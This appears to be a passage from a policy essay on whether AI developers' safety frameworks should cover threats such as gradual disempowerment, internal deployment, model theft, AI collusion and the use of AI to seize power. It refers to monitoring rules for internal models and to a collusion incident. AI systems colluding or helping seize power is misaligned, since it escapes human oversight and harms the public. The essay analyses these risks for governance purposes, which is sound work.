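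Some of the threats are also speculative. Nobody has used AI to take over a state, and critics of the gradual disempowerment argument may be right that voters and owners would correct course in time. General law already covers many of the harms. Hacking, theft of trade secrets and armed rebellion are crimes whether or not the culprit uses AI, and antitrust law applies to companies that agree to fix prices through their AI agents.

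This is a strong argument for leaving gradual disempowerment out of a developer's safety framework, since a developer can't measure it or stop it alone. The argument is much weaker for leaving out internal deployment and theft. OpenAI has shown that a company can write precise rules for its internal models, including how many minutes staff have to investigate an alarm. Collusion no longer looks speculative after the Hugging Face attack. Criminal law works mainly by punishing people afterwards, which is little help if the culprits control the courts or if no person intended the crime.

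A company that keeps its commitments narrow could still explain in its framework why it left out each serious threat and which law, agency or other policy it expects to deal with that threat. OpenAI did much of this when it removed persuasion from its framework in 2025. A similar entry for the use of AI to seize power would take a page or two. If the company could not name anyone responsible for a threat, legislators would know to start with that one.
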